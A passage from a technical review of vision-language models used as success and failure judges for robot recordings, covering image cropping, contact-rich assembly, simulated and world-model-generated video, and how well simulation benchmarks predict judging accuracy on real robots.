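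Where cropping lowered scores, it may have removed objects the model needed to see. PhAIL has 67 failures and 13 successes, and only one pair of results fits its two published scores. Gemini 3 Flash must have labeled all 13 successes correctly both times, but recognized 56 failures from the full frames and 50 from the crops. Most PhAIL failures are attempts that ran out of time. Perhaps the crop sometimes left out an item still waiting in the first bin, though the published scores can't confirm that. In half of the BridgeData V2 failures, the robot handled the wrong object, and a crop around that object could remove the right one.

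Scores on a single source also depend on settings unrelated to cropping. With full frames on RH20T, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.60 in FailBench's main comparison and 0.655 in its cropping experiment. That difference is larger than the 4.6 points that cropping added. Gemma-4-31B-it's two full-frame scores on RoboArena were 0.70 and 0.80. The scores probably differ in part because FailBench used the developers' recommended settings in the main comparison but made the models' output as repeatable as possible in the cropping experiment. Averages across sources were steadier, and Gemini 3 Flash's was about 0.77 both times. A gain or loss of a few points on one source is therefore weak evidence about the effect of cropping.

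### More detail or less distraction?

Cropping can preserve detail that shrinking the image would lose, but it also removes everything around the decisive area, including objects that might mislead the model. To separate these effects, Navasardyan and colleagues kept Gemini 3 Flash as the localizer and gave Gemma-4-31B-it four versions of each recording. One version kept the full frame but blacked out everything outside the rectangle.

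| What the detector received | Mean of 13 sources | RH20T | SimplerEnv | REASSEMBLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full frame | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.727 | 0.608 |
| Full frame, surroundings blacked out | 0.784 | 0.702 | 0.740 | 0.652 |
| Crop at its own size | 0.787 | 0.709 | 0.727 | 0.634 |
| Crop enlarged to the original frame size | 0.774 | 0.742 | 0.700 | 0.617 |

Blacking out the surroundings does not change how many pixels the grapes cover, so finer detail cannot explain the resulting gain of 0.016. Cropping gained only 0.003 more. Enlarging the crop should spread the decisive area over more tokens, but it lowered the mean by 0.013. Judging by these figures, the detector benefited mostly from less distraction or from being told where to look.

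The figures are too close together to settle the question, though. Gemma-4-31B-it's mean with full frames was about 0.75 in the main comparison and 0.768 here, so changing the settings moved it about as much as cropping did. The results also vary by source, with the enlarged crop the best of the four on RH20T and the worst on SimplerEnv. Gemini 3 Flash gained 10.7 points on SimplerEnv from the marked rectangles, but Gemma-4-31B-it did not improve when the same rectangles were used for crops. What Gemini 3 Flash had missed was at least partly visible in the full frames.

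Ge and colleagues found almost the opposite with photographs. Covering the background corrected 23% to 38% of the errors that a close-up could fix, while enlarging the pixels already given to the model corrected 65% to 74%. But these results depended on how much they shrank the images. Near the original size, covering the background or reusing the existing tokens was often enough. FailBench's result would fit this pattern if the detector received most frames at close to their recorded size.

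Robot recordings are often low-resolution, which also limits how much a crop can help. Ali and colleagues used SimplerEnv images of 640 by 512 pixels. If such an image covered 1.15 m of table, the 3 mm gap would be 1.7 pixels wide, and no crop could make it sharper. The model's software may also resize every image to a set number of tokens. In that case it enlarges the ordinary crop anyway, and the last two rows of the table differ less than you would expect from their labels.

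The choice of model that draws the rectangle also matters. The mean was 0.775 when Gemma-4-31B-it both chose the area and judged the result, compared with 0.787 when Gemini 3 Flash chose the area. A laboratory with fixed cameras could avoid localization errors by drawing one generous rectangle by hand for each task. The rectangle should include every object named in the instruction, even those the robot is supposed to leave alone.

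### Contact-rich assembly

The lowest scores in FailBench come from REASSEMBLE, a set of recordings in which a person steers a Franka arm to insert parts into a standard assembly board and remove them. FailBench uses 124 short actions from it, 64 failures and 60 successes, each filmed by two outside cameras and a wrist camera. The thirteen detectors averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.52. None exceeded 0.60 in the main comparison, and a majority vote of the three best reached 0.55.

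In the later cropping runs, Gemma-4-31B-it scored 0.608 with full frames and 0.652 with the surroundings blacked out, so even in the better condition it was wrong about one time in three. With only 124 recordings, each score has a standard error of about 0.04, so both are consistent with the limit of 0.60 in the main comparison.

Success in assembly tasks can depend on a 3 mm gap, so if low resolution were the main cause of errors, cropping should help most on these tasks. With cropping, Gemini 3 Flash's score rose from 0.567 to 0.591, which is only an average gain. Cropping fixed 12 verdicts and broke 9. This is weak evidence against resolution as the main cause, because the original images may have been too coarse for cropping to help, or the localizer may have chosen the wrong area. The failures also include up to eight unsuccessful grasps and up to eight unsuccessful lifts. An object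 that stays on the board when the arm rises should be visible without millimeter detail, so tiny gaps probably don't explain all the errors.

Viewpoint could matter even at high resolution. When the gripper pushes a part into a socket, the fingers and the part often hide the point where the part meets the socket. Three cameras make it less likely that every view is blocked, but they don't rule it out. The models also have trouble reconciling several views, as the grapes example showed. Testing with an added close-up camera level with the board would help separate the effects of angle and detail.

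Navasardyan and colleagues suggest that, besides having trouble with such small parts, the models may not know the board well enough to judge the result. A connector that sticks out by 5 mm might be fully inserted or barely started, depending on its design. Giving the models a picture of the finished board along with the recording might fix this without changing the cameras.

Some outcomes may not be visible in images. A plug that has clicked into place can look the same as one resting in its socket, although a person doing the job would feel the resistance or hear the click. Four of FailBench's sources, including some of the hardest, recorded forces or sound, but the detectors received only images and the instruction. Even people cannot always judge from video. When Chen had one person label 200 robot recordings from public datasets, 65 were too ambiguous to count as success or failure.

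Nobody has published how well people do when they see only the REASSEMBLE images that the detectors got. If people who know the board also scored near 0.60 from those images, the recorded forces would be the next thing to try.

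## Does a model judge simulated or generated images differently from real footage?

In 2023, researchers found that changing how a simulated scene was drawn could determine whether a VLM's reward was good enough to train on. Current VLMs judge video generated by a neural network less accurately than the recordings the video imitates, partly because the generated video contains mistakes. Nobody seems to have tested whether a current VLM judges an ordinary render differently from a camera recording of the same event.

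### How a render differs from a camera image

A render differs from a photograph in several ways:

- A simulated table often has one flat color or a repeating pattern, while a real one has grain, scratches and stains.
- Fast renderers leave out most of the light that bounces between surfaces, and sometimes the thin dark shadow where an object touches the table. People use that shadow to tell whether grapes rest on the table or hang 5 mm above it.
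- A physical camera adds noise, and video compression adds blocky patterns.
- A simulator usually draws a frozen instant, but a camera collects light for a while. If the gripper moves at 0.5 m/s and the exposure lasts 1/60 of a second, the gripper travels about 8 mm during one frame. At the scale used earlier, that smears it over about 2 pixels in a 256-pixel image and 9 pixels in a 1,280-pixel one.
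- Physics engines let solid objects overlap slightly, so the fingertips may sink into a cube, or the cube may tremble in the grip.

Video from a world model has almost the opposite faults. Its surfaces and lighting can look realistic because the model was trained on real video. But the model usually doesn't track objects explicitly, so a cube can change shape or fail to reappear after passing behind the gripper.

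Simulated images could be harder or easier for a VLM to judge than real footage. VLMs learn to interpret images mostly from web pictures, and most of those are photographs. A flat gray shape that represents a cup may therefore produce image tokens that the model associates only weakly with the word "cup". But the web also contains video games, animated films and product renders, so large models have seen many computer-drawn images. A render without noise, blur or clutter could even be easier to judge.

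### CLIP and the mountain car

In *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) used CLIP to compute rewards, scoring each image by its similarity to a sentence that describes the goal. MARVL later adapted this method for changing cameras.

One of their tests was MountainCar, a standard exercise in which a weak car has to get out of a valley and reach the top of a hill. The researchers computed the reward for every position of the car. With the default drawing, the reward peaked in roughly the right place but was poorly shaped elsewhere, so an algorithm would struggle to learn from it. They then kept the task the same but added textures to the mountain and the car, to make the scene look more like "a car at the peak of a mountain".

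The textures helped only in combination with a second sentence that describes the scene without the goal. For a simulated humanoid, for example, the goal sentence was "a humanoid robot kneeling" and the baseline sentence was "a humanoid robot". The method draws a line through the embeddings of the two sentences and discounts whatever part of the image's embedding lies off that line. The published formula can be rearranged as

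reward = 1 - ½ (*d*² + (1 - *α*)² *e*²)

where *e* is the distance from the image's embedding to the line, *d* is the distance along the line from there to the goal sentence, and *α* sets how much of the off-line part to discount. With *α* = 0, this is the ordinary similarity score.

Suppose the car is close to the top in one image, with *d*² = 0.05 and *e*² = 1.46, and farther away in another, with *d*² = 0.09 and *e*² = 1.40. The ordinary score is 0.245 for the closer car and 0.255 for the farther one, so the farther car wrongly scores higher. The difference in the off-line part, *e*², which could come from the style of the drawing, outweighs the difference in the car's position. With *α* = 0.5, the closer car scores higher, at 0.793 compared with 0.780.

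With textures and the baseline sentence, the reward curve came to resemble the slope of the hill. Policies trained on the textured version succeeded every time for most values of *α*, but no policy trained on the default drawing succeeded.

They conjecture that such rewards work better in more photorealistic scenes because those are closer to CLIP's training images. The experiment fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the textures also made the car and the mountain easier to recognize as the objects named in the sentence. On CartPole, another simple exercise, the reward was highest when the pole was upright, as it should be, and training succeeded without added textures. A pole's angle is probably easy to recognize even in a plain drawing.

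In the same study, policies for a simulated humanoid learned five of eight poses, including kneeling and doing the splits, but only with the largest public CLIP model. Today's VLM judges are much larger and were trained on far more images, so this result is weak evidence about how they judge renders.

### RoboCLIP's condition

*RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared a video of each whole attempt with a text description. It used S3D, a video model trained on short clips of people doing everyday tasks, with no robots in them. At the end of each attempt, the software reduced the recording from 128 frames to 32, and S3D turned it into an embedding. The reward was the product of this embedding and the embedding of a sentence such as "robot closing green drawer".

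Before training any robots, they checked whether the video model could interpret the simulator's images. They recorded ten videos per Meta-World task, showing varying degrees of success, and measured how closely the model's reward matched the true reward when given each task's description. The correct description generally gave the closest match. Policies trained with text rewards then learned to close a drawer, close a door and press a button, even before any training on the true reward.

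Sontakke and colleagues write that text can serve as a reward only where the environment looks like the model's training data. Their text experiment doesn't show what happens when a scene fails this condition, because all three tasks come from Meta-World, which had passed the check. For tasks in a simulated kitchen, they replaced the text with a video of a successful attempt in the same simulator. Both sides of the comparison are then renders, so a difference between renders and photographs matters much less.

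That check is still useful for someone who wants to use a VLM in a new simulator. They can pair a few recordings with right and wrong instructions and see whether the model scores the right ones higher. This takes no robot training and would expose a model that cannot tell what the renders show.

### Current models on simulator images

Current VLMs can judge many renders correctly. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Factored World Models via Robot Rendering*, had GPT-5.4 judge 256 simulated clips of a humanoid robot doing 22 household tasks. Given 12 frames per clip and a description of what counted as success, the model agreed with the simulator's record on 209 clips (81.6%). Some of the 47 errors may have occurred because the clip ended before the outcome was visible.

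There is no matching figure for a real humanoid doing the same tasks, so we can't tell from the 81.6% whether the renders made judging harder. On FailBench, Gemini 3 Flash scored about the same on simulated and real sources, but the tasks also differed between the two.

Appearance could matter more for a model trained on one kind of image and used on the other. In *I-FailSense*, a failure detector trained only on simulated recordings was more accurate on real ones than the base model, but its recall fell by 0.40, so it missed many more failures. Training on both kinds of recording reduced the drop in recall to 0.23 and raised precision by 0.27. Training only on real recordings worked best, and the developers suggest that simulated data can interfere with learning what real errors look like. The simulated and real datasets also differ in their rooms and objects, so the images' look may be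 only part of the problem.

Adding a wrist camera as a second view did not help this detector on simulated recordings, but it raised accuracy by 3 points on real ones. Someone who chose the camera set-up in the simulator would therefore have left the wrist camera out.

Some systems give the VLM more than images. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) rebuilds real scenes in a simulator, runs policies there and has Gemini 2.5 Pro estimate the progress at each frame, using both the images and the simulator's record of robot and object positions. If a render makes it hard to tell whether, for example, a grape touches a box, the model can check the recorded positions. That makes the scores more reliable, but we can learn little from them about how the same model would judge from images alone.

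### What counts as a wrong verdict on a generated video?

Researchers increasingly test policies inside world models. The policy proposes a movement, the world model generates the next images, and the policy reacts to them. A VLM then judges the finished video, because a world model usually has no stored object positions to check.

Suppose a real robot puts the grapes in the box, but the world model, given the same movements, generates a video of them falling beside it. A judge that answers "failure" has described the video correctly, but it would be marked wrong if its verdict were compared with the real outcome. Comparing the verdict with a person's judgment of the generated video avoids this.

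Kim and colleagues gave the recorded actions from the 256 simulator clips to two world models and had GPT-5.4 judge the generated videos. One world model received the robot's planned movement as rendered images of the arm, and the other received it as numbers. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 81.6% on the simulator's own clips to 66.4% and 64.5% on the generated videos. Because its verdicts were compared with the simulator's outcomes, the errors on generated videos include both GPT-5.4's misjudgments and cases where the video showed a different outcome from the simulator's.

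They also selected 160 clips, half of them successes, on which GPT-5.4 had judged the simulator's video correctly. On the generated versions, it was right 75.0% of the time with the first world model and 70.6% with the second. So 25.0% and 29.4% of its verdicts flipped, even though the commanded actions had not changed. Some might also have flipped if it had judged the simulator's video again, because it answered only once per clip and only clips it got right were selected.

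A test on five other simulated tasks shows how much the video matters. It used 50 successes and 50 failures, with the same judge, prompt and actions for both world models.

| World model's input | Successes recognized | Failures recognized | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered robot movement | 18 of 50 | 48 of 50 | 66% |
| Numbers | 0 of 50 | 49 of 50 | 49% |

The judge was the same in both rows, so the 17-point gap must come from the videos. Successes are also mistaken for failures more often than the reverse, because success needs the gripper, the object and the goal to come together correctly, and a small error in the video can spoil that. A failed attempt will usually still look like a failure even if the video contains errors.

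*GE-Sim 2.0* (2026), a world model for two-armed robots, comes closer to a comparison with real footage. Its judge is based on Robometer's design but gives only a success label for each frame. It doesn't estimate progress because detours and retries in real recordings make it hard to say how much of the task is done. People marked the frame at which each training attempt succeeded, and the judge learned to label frames as successful from that point on. All of its training recordings came from real robots.

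The developers tested this judge on generated videos and on real recordings of the same six tasks. Wan and colleagues report that the two accuracies differed by eight points, which the developers attribute to artifacts in the generated video rather than to task difficulty. The evaluation set has 20 real episodes per task. If each accuracy comes from 120 videos, eight points is about ten verdicts. Artifacts could plausibly cause that difference, but its size is uncertain with so few videos.

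### Judges validated on real video and used on generated video

Few developers test their judge on both real and generated video. *WorldGym* (Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) had a VLM judge real robot recordings from RT-1, a Google robotics project. Against the known success labels, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.89. The developers then used it to score policies on generated clips. In their audit, Wan and colleagues list WorldGym as one of two resources whose judge nobody had tested on generated video. Given the drops described above, the judge's balanced accuracy on generated clips is probably below 0.89.

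*OSCAR* (2026), another world model for robots, has the same gap. Its developers had GPT-5 judge 100 real clips, using 32 frames from each, from RoboArena, a benchmark in which several laboratories test robot policies. GPT-5 recognized 90% of failures and 66% of successes, a balanced accuracy of 0.78. They then used the same prompt on generated video.

Such a judge can still rank policies correctly. If a policy truly succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts, the judge will report

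reported success = 0.66*p* + 0.10 (1 - *p*) = 0.10 + 0.56*p*

A policy that succeeds 60% of the time would score 44%, and one that succeeds 40% of the time would score 32%. The order is right, but the gap shrinks from 20 points to 11. The ranking is reliable only if the error rates are the same for every policy. If one policy moves the arm faster and the world model loses track of objects more often as a result, more of its successes will be missed, and it could score below a worse policy.

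### GigaWorld-1's fine-tuned judge

A judge can also learn directly from people's scores of generated video. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, had people rate videos in which policies acted inside world models. Three annotators scored each one on a scale from 0 to 3:

| Score | Same outcome as the real attempt? | Quality of the video |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | Good |
| 2 | Yes | Flawed |
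| 1 | No | Good |
| 0 | No | Collapsed |

They then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B to predict these scores from 15 to 32 frames of a three-camera video. During training, errors in the overall score counted far more than errors in the written explanation.

The model exactly matched the human score on 87.8% of more than 5,000 videos and was off by one level on 11.4%. Its rank correlation with the human scores was 0.757, and its quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.73. Since exact agreement was that high and the correlation only moderate, most videos probably got the same score, which makes agreement easier.

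An error of one level can also be serious. A judge that gives a 2 where people gave a 1 has the outcome wrong, because one of those scores means the video matched the real attempt and the other means it didn't. The overall figures don't separate this error from a harmless confusion of 2 and 3. The score also depends on what happened on the real robot, but the judge sees only the generated video and a task prompt. Unless the prompt reveals the real outcome, the judge has to infer from the video alone whether it matches what happened.

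A fine-tuned VLM can imitate people's ratings of generated video fairly well, but this doesn't show that it would label success equally well on real and generated recordings. The test contains only generated recordings, and its score combines task outcome with image quality.

Ma and colleagues also used VLMs without this training to rate video quality automatically, and compared their ratings with human scores across the world models submitted to a public competition. Qwen3-VL's ratings of whether a video followed the instruction had a correlation of 0.84 with the human scores, but its ratings of whether contact, force and friction looked right had a correlation of -0.11, or practically none. Generated videos often get contact wrong, and a VLM without this training is apparently poor at noticing it.

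### RoboWorld and the wrist view

In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested whether scores from generated video reproduce a ranking of real policies. They ran eight policies in a world model, starting from the first images of real RoboArena episodes, and had GPT-4o (2024) judge the resulting 4,186 videos. Each 30-second video shows views from two fixed cameras and a wrist camera. GPT-4o scored each half of a video separately, using 15 frames sampled at one per second, and the higher score counted.

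Jeon and colleagues expected the world model to make mistakes, so they had the judge score each attempt from 0 to 5 instead of labeling it a success or failure. If the robot picks up the right object and the object then vanishes from the video, a yes-or-no judge would call the attempt a failure even though the policy did nothing wrong. On the 0-to-5 scale, a success scores 5, and an attempt can still score 4 if the video breaks down after the robot has begun to handle the object. If the video breaks down earlier, while the robot is approaching, the attempt scores 1.

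The prompt also required GPT-4o to judge success from the two fixed views and use the wrist view only to spot mistakes in the video, such as an object that appears in one view but not another. The table shows the rank correlation between the policies' scores and their places on the real leaderboard.

| How GPT-4o scored the videos | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Scale from 0 to 5, success judged from the fixed views | 0.970 |
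| Success or failure only | 0.922 |
| Scale from 0 to 5, success judged from all three views | 0.862 |

Letting the wrist view count toward success lowered the correlation more than dropping the scale did. Jeon and colleagues attribute this to more artifacts in the wrist view, which is hard to generate because it changes quickly as the arm moves. In the ROVER experiments, which used simulated images, the wrist view worked best.

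Artifacts in the wrist view are a plausible reason GPT-4o did worse with three views than with two, but this was not tested separately. GPT-4o might also have been worse at combining three views, whatever their quality. Running the two-view and three-view prompts on real recordings of the same policies would distinguish these explanations. If adding the wrist view did no harm there, artifacts would be the likely cause.

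The differences are also smaller than they look, because with only eight policies, a small change in ranking moves the correlation a lot. Moving one policy three places in an otherwise perfect ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.857, and swapping two neighboring policies lowers it to 0.976. So the drop from 0.970 to 0.862 could come from one or two misplaced policies.

A high correlation with a leaderboard is also weak evidence that individual verdicts are accurate. Each policy's score averages more than 500 videos, so many errors cancel out. This averaging helps when ranking policies, but not when using each verdict as a reward.

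The ranking still closely matched the real leaderboard when the researchers changed the judge or the look of the scenes. The Pearson correlation with the leaderboard was 0.989 with GPT-4o as the judge and 0.944 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. It was 0.970 when an image editor turned the starting pictures into places such as a spacecraft or a mine tunnel.

### Why only paired clips can answer the question

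If a judge scores 80% on real recordings and 70% on simulated ones, the renders may be harder to read, or the simulated tasks themselves may be harder to judge. Even tasks with the same name can differ in difficulty. For example, "put the cup on the plate" is easier to judge with a white cup on a red plate than with two white objects.

The comparison needs pairs of clips that show the same movement and the same outcome, once filmed and once rendered. A laboratory could make them as follows:

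1. Film an attempt with a calibrated camera, and record the positions of the robot and of every object at each frame.
2. Place the simulated robot and objects at exactly those positions, frame by frame, without simulating any forces.
3. Render the scene from the same camera position, with the same field of view, and save it at the same size.
4. Have a person confirm that both clips show the same outcome.
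5. Give both clips to the VLM with the same prompt, and count how often the verdict changes.

If the simulator instead receives only the motor commands and computes the contact itself, the simulated grapes might slip out of the gripper even though the real ones stayed in, and a changed verdict could then be correct. Kim and colleagues note that a robot's logged positions already reflect what happened when it touched the scene. The logged positions are therefore unsuitable as input for a world model meant to predict the outcome, but they are necessary for this test.

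No published study seems to have tested whether VLMs judge simulated or generated images differently from real footage, though some of the material for such a test exists. *DemoFoundry* (2026) pairs real robot videos with simulated "proxy" videos of the same trajectories, and uses the pairs to train and test software that makes renders look photographic. Training on them reduced one video generator's squared error per pixel, measured against the real footage, by about 70% (5.1 decibels). But two images can match in most pixels and still differ in the few that show whether the robot's fingers touch a cup. Having a VLM judge both videos in each pair would directly measure whether its judgments differ, provided the pairs include failed attempts.

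*Real2Gym* (2026) rebuilds recorded demonstrations in a simulator and has GPT-6 Astra score how well the simulated version matches the original and judge whether it succeeds. Asking the model to also judge whether the original recording succeeds would give a rough paired test of whether it treats simulated and real footage differently. The simulator computes contact, so a simulated attempt can end differently from the original, and a person would still have to discard those pairs.

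Suppose a laboratory makes 200 good pairs, and the VLM is right on 160 of the filmed clips and 150 of the rendered ones. To test whether that difference could be due to chance, the laboratory can count the pairs where the VLM was right on only one clip. If it was right on only the filmed clip in 22 pairs and only the rendered clip in 12, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight. With 400 pairs in the same proportions, it would occur about one time in fifty. The laboratory should also have the VLM judge each filmed clip twice, because some verdicts change even when the images are the same.

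If renders turn out to be harder to judge, the laboratory could use the same pairs to find out why. It could add camera noise, motion blur, better shadows and photographed textures to the renders one at a time, and check which addition makes the model's verdicts match those on the real footage.

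## Do results on simulation benchmarks predict labeling quality on physical robots?

In FailBench, a judge's average score on simulated recordings was close to its average score on real ones. But the simulated average poorly predicted the judge's score on any single real dataset, and choosing a judge by its score on one of the simulated datasets would have meant choosing the wrong one. Improvements tested in simulation have mostly helped on real recordings too, but by different amounts.

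Suppose a laboratory tests several VLMs on simulated recordings, and the best one labels 80% of the attempts correctly. The laboratory might expect that VLM to label 80% correctly on its own robot, or only to remain the best of the group. If a second camera halves the errors in simulation, the laboratory might also expect it to halve them on the robot. One of these expectations can hold when another fails. If every VLM's accuracy fell by 15 percentage points on real footage, the best one would still rank first, but it would label only 65% of the attempts correctly.

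### The same accuracy

Half of FailBench's 600 simulated attempts come from SimplerEnv, where policies for a Google robot run in simulated scenes, and half are Robometer's test recordings from the simulated benchmarks Meta-World and LIBERO. The labels come from the simulators' own success checks. On average, the thirteen judges scored 1.3 points higher on these two sources than on the eleven real sources that contain both successes and failures.

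The table shows balanced accuracy for eight of the judges. ViFailback-8B, like Guardian, was built to detect robot failures.

| Judge | Real sources, average | Simulated sources, average | Robometer's simulated recordings | SimplerEnv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
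| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Guardian | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| ViFailback-8B | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

The average gap between simulation and real robots is small partly because larger gaps in opposite directions cancel out. The two Qwen models scored 7 points higher in simulation, and ViFailback-8B scored 6 points lower. For most of the others, the simulated average was within 3 points of the real one.

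But each laboratory works with its own data, and Gemini 3 Flash's scores on the eleven real datasets ranged from 0.60 (RH20T and REASSEMBLE) to 0.90 (RoboFAC). Using its simulated average of 0.77 to predict those scores would give an average error of more than 9 points. Some of that error is chance, because several datasets have 100 attempts or fewer, but the 17-point gap on the 300 attempts from RH20T is too large to be chance.

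Simulation is also likely to miss the hardest cases. *RobotArena ∞*, which rebuilds real scenes in a simulator, reports that simulators still struggle with fine contact, such as plugging a charger into a socket. FailBench's judges did worst on contact-rich assembly, and neither of its simulated sources is devoted to it. A laboratory that assembles parts could therefore choose a judge that scores well in simulation but does barely better than guessing on the laboratory's own tasks.

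The *I-FailSense* detector was about 85% accurate in its developers' simulated tests but did much worse outside the benchmark it was developed on. When Navasardyan and colleagues tested FailSense-Calvin-3B, the version trained on the simulated CALVIN benchmark, it scored 0.50 on FailBench's real sources and 0.53 on its simulated ones. Moving to real footage can't be the main reason for the drop, because the detector did almost as badly in other simulators. Most of FailBench's questions are about attempts that went wrong during execution, whereas the detector had learned to spot a robot doing the wrong task.

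### The same ranking

The thirteen judges' published averages on simulated and real recordings have a rank correlation of 0.95. Much of that correlation comes from the wide gap between good and useless judges. Several score close to 0.50 everywhere, and almost any test would rank them below Gemini 3 Flash. A laboratory choosing a judge cares more about the order near the top, and among the five judges that did best on real recordings, the correlation is 0.7.

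Predictions get worse with only one simulated source. The table gives the rank correlation between the judges' scores on one source and their average scores over the real sources.

| Source used to rank the judges | All 13 judges | The 5 best on real recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Both simulated sources, averaged | 0.95 | 0.7 |
| Robometer's simulated recordings | 0.77 | 0.9 |
| SimplerEnv | 0.82 | -0.3 |

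A laboratory that tested only on SimplerEnv would have chosen Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which scored 0.79 there. On real recordings, that model averages 0.68, 8 points below Gemini 3 Flash. Its 7-point lead on SimplerEnv may be partly due to chance, because with 300 attempts that is only about twice the random error of such a difference. Cropping the images could also have reversed the choice, since it raised Gemini 3 Flash's SimplerEnv score to 0.80.

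The two simulated sources also rank the thirteen judges differently. The correlation between their rankings is only about 0.5, lower than the correlation of either one with the real average. RoboReward-8B is second on SimplerEnv but last on Robometer's simulated recordings, where it scores 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. This may be because RoboReward was trained on real robot recordings, which SimplerEnv resembles more than Meta-World and LIBERO do. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the difference in tasks could also be a reason.

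Simulation may not be the real problem, because a single real dataset can mislead just as badly. Guardian came first on the BridgeData V2 source with 0.85, but it averages 0.62 over the real sources. Guardian's developers had built that source, which gave it an advantage. The ranking of all thirteen judges on BridgeData V2 correlates at about 0.55 with their averages over the real sources, which is lower than for either simulated source. However, Gemini 3 Flash or Gemma-4-31B-it came first on nine of the eleven real sources, and a laboratory would do well with either.

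The closest FailBench comes to a matched comparison is Robometer's real and simulated test recordings, which both show a single fixed outside view. The thirteen judges' scores on the two sets differ by about 4 points on average, and the rankings correlate at about 0.88. This agreement is encouraging, but the robots and tasks differ, so the two sets may just happen to be about equally hard.

The thirteen judges' published average scores differ slightly less on real recordings (a variance of about 0.0074) than in simulation (0.0089). Navasardyan and colleagues report a variance of 0.0135 for real recordings, and so also warn that simulation hides differences between judges. But a figure near 0.0135 results only from treating all 143 real scores separately, which also counts the difference between easy and hard datasets. A stronger reason for caution is that the comparison used only two simulated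 sources, and a different judge scored best on each.

### The same gain from an improvement

Published results allow five comparisons of how much a change helped in simulation and on real recordings.

| Change | Measure | Gain in simulation | Gain on real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint input instead of averaging two cameras (*AnyviewMeter*) | Reduction in MAE | 41% to 69% | 21% |
| Cropping, with Gemini 3 Flash as judge | Balanced accuracy | 4 points | 2 points |
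| Cropping, with Gemma-4-31B-it as judge | Balanced accuracy | 0 points | 2 points |
| Adding preference training (Robometer) | Kendall's tau | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Adding failed attempts to the training data (Robometer) | Kendall's tau | 0.18 | 0.10 |

In three cases, the gain on real recordings was about half the simulated gain or less, and in another it was about twice the simulated gain. With Gemma-4-31B-it as the judge, a change that helped on real recordings produced no gain in simulation.

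#### Two cameras

*AnyviewMeter*'s real experiment defined progress as elapsed time, used only successful demonstrations, and put the second camera on the wrist instead of fixing it in place. Because of these conditions, its results don't establish that joint input is only a third or half as useful on a physical robot as in simulation.

The time-based labels alone could account for much of the gap. People steer robots at different speeds, so the gripper might reach the cup after 30% of one demonstration and 45% of another. The images may look the same, but the labeled progress would be 0.30 and 0.45. A model's best answer from the images would be about 0.375 both times, which leaves an error of 0.075 that extra cameras can't remove.

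The real errors were 0.103 with averaging and 0.081 with joint input, a 21% reduction. If uneven speed caused 0.06 of each, joint input would have cut the remaining error by about half, from 0.043 to 0.021. The 0.06 is only an illustration, and errors don't add exactly, but a 21% reduction measured with time-based labels can be consistent with a much larger reduction in the errors that a camera can fix.

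The developers could make a better comparison without a physical robot by repeating the simulated experiment with a fixed camera and a wrist camera. They would use only successful attempts and take elapsed time as the label. If the gain fell to about 20%, the set-up would explain the difference. If it stayed above 40%, the more likely cause would be something about real images or real robots.

#### Cropping

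The cropping comparison has fewer confounding factors because the judge, prompt and labels stay the same within each source. But its simulated average again depends on only two datasets. Gemini 3 Flash's gain in simulation came entirely from SimplerEnv. Gemma-4-31B-it gained nothing on SimplerEnv and lost 0.3 points on Robometer's simulated recordings.

Cropping raised Gemma-4-31B-it's score as a judge by an average of 2.4 points on the eleven real sources, about as much as it raised Gemini 3 Flash's, but a developer who tried it with Gemma in simulation would probably have dropped it. Similarly, the second viewpoint in *I-FailSense* gave no gain in simulation and a small one on real recordings.

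#### Robometer's training

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues measured what each part of Robometer's training contributed, both in simulation and on real recordings. In simulation, they trained on 1,709 successful demonstrations from four LIBERO task sets and tested on unseen tasks from a fifth, LIBERO-90. They later added 1,929 failed attempts to the training data. For the test on real recordings, they trained on Robometer's full training set and tested on 976 recordings from three institutions. These included robots and human hands that may not have appeared in the training data.

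| Training | LIBERO-90: VOC | LIBERO-90: tau | Real: VOC | Real: tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Progress and preferences | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Progress, preferences and failed attempts | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.64 |

Kendall's tau ranks the three versions in the same order on LIBERO, the simulation benchmark, and on real recordings, so someone who developed the method only on LIBERO would have chosen the right version. They would have overestimated its quality, though, because tau was 0.92 in simulation and 0.64 on real recordings. They would also have concluded that failed attempts matter more than preference training, while the real recordings showed the opposite.

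VOC measured in simulation is a less reliable predictor. Preference training lowered it by 0.06 in simulation but raised it by 0.02 on real recordings, so a developer who looked only at VOC on LIBERO might have left preference training out.

These figures compare training methods, because one model was tested in simulation and another on real recordings. The two models were also trained on very different amounts of data. The experiment therefore can't show whether a single trained model judges equally well in both settings. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues also chose not to report Kendall's tau for a second set of test recordings, because the only failures in that set came from simulation.

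### Predicting which policy succeeds is a different question

Much research on simulation and real robots asks whether a policy that does well in a simulator will do well on hardware. A simulator can predict this well even if a VLM labels real videos less accurately than simulated ones. Suppose a policy puts grapes in a box 60% of the time both in the simulator and on the robot, so the simulator predicts its success rate exactly. The VLM could still label 90% of the simulated videos correctly and only 70% of the real ones, perhaps because the real camera is in a different position. Conversely, the policy might succeed 80% of the time in the simulator and 40% on hardware, while the VLM labels both sets of videos equally well.

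According to *RobotArena ∞*, policies' results on SimplerEnv correlate strongly with their results in the real scenes it copies. Yet SimplerEnv was the source on which Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking ranked above Gemini 3 Flash.
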